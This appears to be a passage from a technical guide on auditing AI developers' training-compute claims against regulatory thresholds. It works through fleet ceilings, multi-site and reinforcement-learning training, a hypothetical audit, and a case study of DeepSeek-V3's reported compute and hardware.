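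Mixed hardware can further limit the share of a fleet that one training run uses. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips used about half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025, with Nvidia GPUs and TPUs using the rest. Developers usually pre-train a model on a single type of chip, because different types need different software and the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones. A determined developer could work around these problems.

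### Training across several sites

A cluster sets a firm limit on the size of a training run only if the developer can't connect it to another cluster. Training across sites has been possible since at least 2023, when Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips in more than one data centre. Whether it is practical depends on the size of the model, the speed of the link and how often the sites exchange results.

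Suppose two sites are training a model with 400 billion parameters. Each site first combines the adjustments from its own chips. At two bytes per parameter, it then has to send 800 gigabytes to the other site. If a step takes 10 seconds of computing and the chips wait during each exchange, the share of time they spend computing is:

| Link speed | Exchange after | Time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
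|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10 terabits per second | Every step | 0.64 seconds | 94% |
| 100 gigabits per second | Every step | 64 seconds | 14% |
| 100 gigabits per second | Every 100 steps | 64 seconds | 94% |

With the fast link, the two sites work almost as well as one. With the slow link, the chips would be idle most of the time if they exchanged results after every step, but exchanging them every 100 steps avoids this. The model may then learn less from each step, but this makes no difference for a compute threshold, because the chips still perform the operations.

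The auditor should therefore ask for each site's network diagram and for any fibre leases and bandwidth contracts between sites. Large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon have fast private networks between their data centres, so it is safest to treat their sites as connected unless good evidence shows otherwise. For Anthropic, that would mean adding the Mississippi site's roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents to Project Rainier's 470,000, which would raise the ceiling by 43%.

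Reinforcement learning weakens the limit further, because much of the work needs very little communication between chips. Many copies of the model generate answers to problems, a grader scores the answers, and a separate group of chips uses the scores to adjust the parameters. Only that last group needs the fast connections of pre-training. The chips that generate the answers receive updated parameters from time to time and send back text.

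Sending text between sites takes very little bandwidth. At four bytes per token, a site that generated 10 million tokens a second would send 40 megabytes a second, about 0.3% of what a 100-gigabit link can carry. The same link could deliver a fresh copy of the 400-billion-parameter model in about a minute. The sites could be on different continents and use different types of chip.

Even chips that normally serve users can contribute to a training run, since they already run copies of the company's models. A developer could switch them to reinforcement learning at night, when fewer people are using its products. So an accounting split between research and serving wouldn't give an auditor a hard limit on how much of the fleet a run used either.

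These scattered chips can add a lot of compute. If Anthropic had pre-trained a model at Project Rainier and used the other 720,000 H100-equivalents to generate answers for 90 days, those chips would have performed 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP at only 10% utilisation. That is more than five times California's threshold, without counting the pre-training.

An auditor can therefore rely on the cluster limit only for a claim about pre-training, and only after checking the links between sites. For a claim that includes reinforcement learning, the auditor has to use the ceiling for the whole fleet, unless the developer's job records show which chips took part.

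## Reaching a verdict on a claim

An auditor can use a compute ceiling to judge whether a training run of a given size would have fitted on the recorded hardware. The easiest approach is to reach a verdict on the run first, then apply it to the claim. If a developer says it trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, the auditor tests a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the developer says none of its runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the auditor tests a run just above that size, because one such run would make the claim false.

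| Verdict on a run of size X | When it applies | "This run used at least X" | "No run exceeded X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | X is above the ceiling, even with every input at its most generous | False | True |
| Possible | X is within the ceiling | May be true | Unproved |
| Not tested by this evidence | There is no reliable ceiling, or a ceiling can't answer the question | No finding | No finding |

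The verdicts "possible" and "not tested" are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a run, and a critic suspects the true figure was 6 × 10^25. If the ceiling is 10^27, both figures fit under it, so the reported run is "possible" but the critic's accusation is "not tested". "Not tested" is also the right verdict if the developer won't give dates, or if the auditor has seen the developer's asset register but doesn't know what hardware the developer rents.

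### When every input is a range

An auditor should call a run impossible only after calculating the highest possible ceiling, which means including every doubtful batch of chips and assuming the longest period the records allow, the fastest number format and full peak throughput. The claimed figure may have a range too. With the EU's 30% allowance, a reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is impossible only if the ceiling is below 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

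Statistical estimates seldom justify calling a claim impossible. A 90% range usually leaves a 5% chance that the true value is above it. If an outsider estimates a fleet from capital expenditure, a claim just above the range is very unlikely but still possible.

If the run is possible, the auditor should find out which input the verdict depends on and look for better evidence on that one.

### A worked case

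A hypothetical developer tells a regulator that none of its training runs in the 120 days from 1 March to 28 June 2026 exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Every run started from scratch within those dates, and each run's total includes fine-tuning.

The developer's register lists 2,500 servers with eight H100s each, all in service before 1 March. The suppliers' lists match the register, and a random sample on site found no missing or unrecorded chips. The auditor therefore starts with 20,000 H100s. The last column of the table adds 5,000 leased chips, which the auditor discovers later.

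| Assumption | 20,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 bits, 40% utilisation | 8.2 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 16 bits, 50% utilisation | 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.28 × 10^26 |
| 16 bits, at peak | 2.05 × 10^26 | 2.56 × 10^26 |
| 8 bits, at peak | 4.10 × 10^26 | 5.13 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation needed for 10^26 at 16 bits | 49% | 39% |

The claim is unproved because a run above 10^26 FLOP is possible. A run would stay below that threshold at 40% utilization but could pass it at 49%, and the *Deep Ignorance* project averaged 56% on its H100s. At 8-bit precision, 24% of peak would be enough. Nothing so far suggests that the developer is lying.

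Checking the chip count again wouldn't help much. At 16-bit peak, the run becomes impossible only if the developer had fewer than about 9,750 chips, and the register is very unlikely to be wrong by half. The auditor needs evidence of how high utilisation could have been.

The developer offers the log of its largest disclosed run, which averaged 400 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, or 40% of the 16-bit peak. The log is good evidence about that run, but an undisclosed run could have been more efficient.

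Records from the software that assigns jobs to chips are more useful, because they cover all the work on the cluster. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 28.1 million H100-hours at 16-bit peak, or 14.0 million at 8-bit peak. Suppose the records show that the largest job used 12 million of the 57.6 million hours available. Even at 8-bit peak, that job could have done only 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which rules out a run above 10^26 on these chips. Before reaching that verdict, the auditor should add together any jobs that trained the same model, since a developer can stop a run and restart it under another name.

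The auditor then finds a lease for 5,000 H100s at a cloud company, available for all 120 days. With these chips, a run could pass the threshold at ordinary utilisation. The lease also adds 14.4 million chip-hours that the developer's job records don't cover. If all of those hours went into the largest job, its total would be 26.4 million chip-hours, enough for 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit peak, so the claim is unproved again.

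The cloud company's usage records or the configuration files for the jobs on both sets of chips might settle the matter. If every large job used 16-bit arithmetic throughout, 26.4 million hours could produce at most 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the claim is true for all 25,000 chips. A 6% margin is enough because no real run reaches peak throughput.

Suppose instead that the developer wants to look large and tells investors that it did a run of at least 3 × 10^26 FLOP on the original 20,000 chips. That is above the 16-bit peak but 73% of the 8-bit peak, so the run is theoretically possible. Since 73% is unusually high utilization, the auditor should ask for training logs. A claim of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be impossible at either precision.

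### DeepSeek-V3's reported training

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023. In December 2024 it released V3, a mixture-of-experts model that anyone can download. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to check the claimed compute in more than one way.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. It has the same speed for AI arithmetic but slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

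6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At peak 16-bit throughput, the reported chip-hours could supply 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the run needed 33% utilisation. That is well within the usual range, so the verdict is "possible".

However, V3 was an early example of a very large model trained partly in 8 bits. At peak 8-bit speed, the same chip-hours could supply 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. An auditor with only the chip-hours could not have proved that V3 stayed below 10^25 FLOP and would also have needed the model's design.

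DeepSeek's later paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is almost identical to the 2.664 million the original report gives for pre-training. The later paper also puts utilisation at 39% or 44% of the 16-bit peak, depending on how it counts attention operations. Those percentages imply 3.7 × 10^24 or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. These totals are higher than the simple formula's result partly because the formula leaves out attention operations.

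*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate, based on the model's design, of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours.

The number of tokens is the hardest of these figures to verify, because only DeepSeek knows how much text it processed, whereas anyone can count the parameters in the published model. If pre-training took ten times the reported compute, DeepSeek would have needed about 148 trillion tokens. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with a much larger compute budget, imply about 15.6 trillion. A tenfold understatement is therefore hard to believe, but it is more difficult to rule out a smaller one.

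### Why 2,048 chips and 50,000 chips can both be true

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, January 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs. These included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips and used them at several locations for trading, research, training and serving users.

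The estimate of 50,000 chips is for the whole fleet. The 2,048 H800s used in the V3 training run would be about 4% of that fleet by number, but a larger share of its computing power. Nvidia rates the H20 at about 148 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits, or 15% of an H100. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s, the fleet was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. In 57 days it could do at most 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits, or 2.4 × 10^26 at 8 bits. The 16-bit figure is 36 times V3's training compute, which is similar to the ratios estimated for Google and Meta.

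The estimated fleet of 50,000 chips would have had room for a V3 training run ten times the reported size, so the estimate neither supports nor contradicts DeepSeek's figure. The verdict on whether DeepSeek understated V3's training compute is "not tested by this evidence".

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that DeepSeek designed its network for up to 16,384 GPUs but deployed "just over two thousand" because of policy and regulatory constraints. The deployed figure does not necessarily contradict the larger number, because it describes the network on which DeepSeek trained V3, and the company could have had other clusters.

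### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated its widely quoted training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, which gives $5.576 million. This consists of $5.328 million for pre-training, $238,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and $10,000 for post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the total excludes earlier research and experiments.

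Patel and colleagues objected to people treating DeepSeek's figure as the full cost of V3, which they compared to quoting the price of one component as the price of a whole product. They estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. Their objection is fair, but it applies to how others used the figure, since DeepSeek had stated what the figure left out. They also described the figure as the cost of pre-training alone, which is slightly too narrow.

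Even the 2,048 chips for this one run would have cost $61 million to buy at $30,000 each, far more than $5.6 million. DeepSeek could use them for other work after V3, so only part of that cost counts toward the model.

Chip-hours are a better basis than dollars for checking compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* gives an estimate within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure for chip-hours, but its cost estimate of $2.9 million is roughly half of DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing.

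DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to help teach V3 to reason. If that model generated training text for V3, the EU rule would count the compute used to generate it, so an auditor should still ask whether the 5,000 chip-hours reported for post-training include that compute.

### What has emerged since

In July 2026 a transcript of a May meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors spread online. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), a copy of the transcript on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, says in its summary that DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, but the page's description gives that figure for China. The description can't be right, because Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies hold around a million H100-equivalents.

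The transcript is probably genuine, but its numbers may not be accurate. 李 and 温 (2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that institutional investors in DeepSeek confirmed the contents. Feng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not officially confirm them. 虎嗅网 warns that software transcribed the recording and that figures may be wrong. Fortune (2026) attributes DeepSeek's pause of a fundraising round partly to Liang's frustration over the online reports, but a fake transcript might have frustrated him just as much.

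If "H-equivalent" means H100-equivalent, 20,000 is close to the 24,500 calculated from the SemiAnalysis estimate. The two estimates could describe much the same fleet, even though one is of 50,000 chips. But they are 16 months apart, and DeepSeek may have gained and retired chips in between.

New evidence about DeepSeek's hardware came from the models themselves. Training starts from random numbers whose pattern can depend on the chip that generated them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, describes recovering traces of these numbers from published models and searching for hardware that would reproduce them. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

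DeepSeek's V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper chips, which fits the company's account. Both versions of V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. The larger version, V4-Pro, probably needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them, though the estimate ranges from 750 to 6,000. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

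ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also judged that the model probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs. However, the fingerprint only identifies the chip that generated the starting values, so it doesn't prove that Blackwells were used for the rest of the training. It also can't show where the chips were or who owned them. Location and ownership matter for the perimeter because, according to 李 and 温, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters. If the company also rented Blackwells abroad, its register would not list them.

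An auditor checking a training compute claim for DeepSeek's V5 may need Huawei's shipment lists as well as Nvidia's. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) says that DeepSeek plans to train the model mainly on that chip in 2027. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

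Liang also said that training a model as big as the world's largest would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s. That implies that one GB300 is equivalent to four 950s, and that each 950 is equivalent to very roughly 0.6 of an H100.

### Wording a finding

A useful finding includes the period, the perimeter, the numerical precision, the assumed utilisation and the size of run the auditor could have missed. "The records are consistent with the claim" is a poor finding, because many readers will take it to mean that the auditor confirmed the claim.

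For the invented developer, suppose the checks of suppliers and power contracts would have revealed any undisclosed site with 500 or more H100s. The finding could read:

> Between 1 March and 28 June 2026, the developer and its affiliates carried out no training run above 10^26 FLOP on the 20,000 H100s they owned and the 5,000 they leased. Job records limit the largest possible run to 26.4 million chip-hours. We assumed 100% utilisation at 16-bit precision, which the configuration files support. An undisclosed site with fewer than 500 H100s could have escaped our checks and carried out a separate run of up to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 8-bit precision.

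Adding 500 undisclosed chips to the largest possible run would raise it to only 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit peak, so the conclusion still holds. But the finding would be of little use to a European regulator, because a run just above the EU threshold could have escaped detection.

The finding should also separate what the auditor checked from what the developer supplied. Unemployment Labs does this well in its table of models. It lists DeepSeek V3's chip as Hopper, notes that the developer disclosed H800s, and explains that the fingerprint can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200.

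A finding on V3 could use the same approach:

> DeepSeek's reported 2,048 H800s could have done V3's training, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in 57 days at 33% of their 16-bit peak. This covers only V3's official training and relies on DeepSeek's own figures for chip-hours and tokens. We did not verify the company's other hardware. If it had 20,000 H800s and H100s in total, as SemiAnalysis estimated, the remaining chips could have done another run of about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same period at 40% of their 16-bit peak, or at most 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP at their full 8-bit peak.
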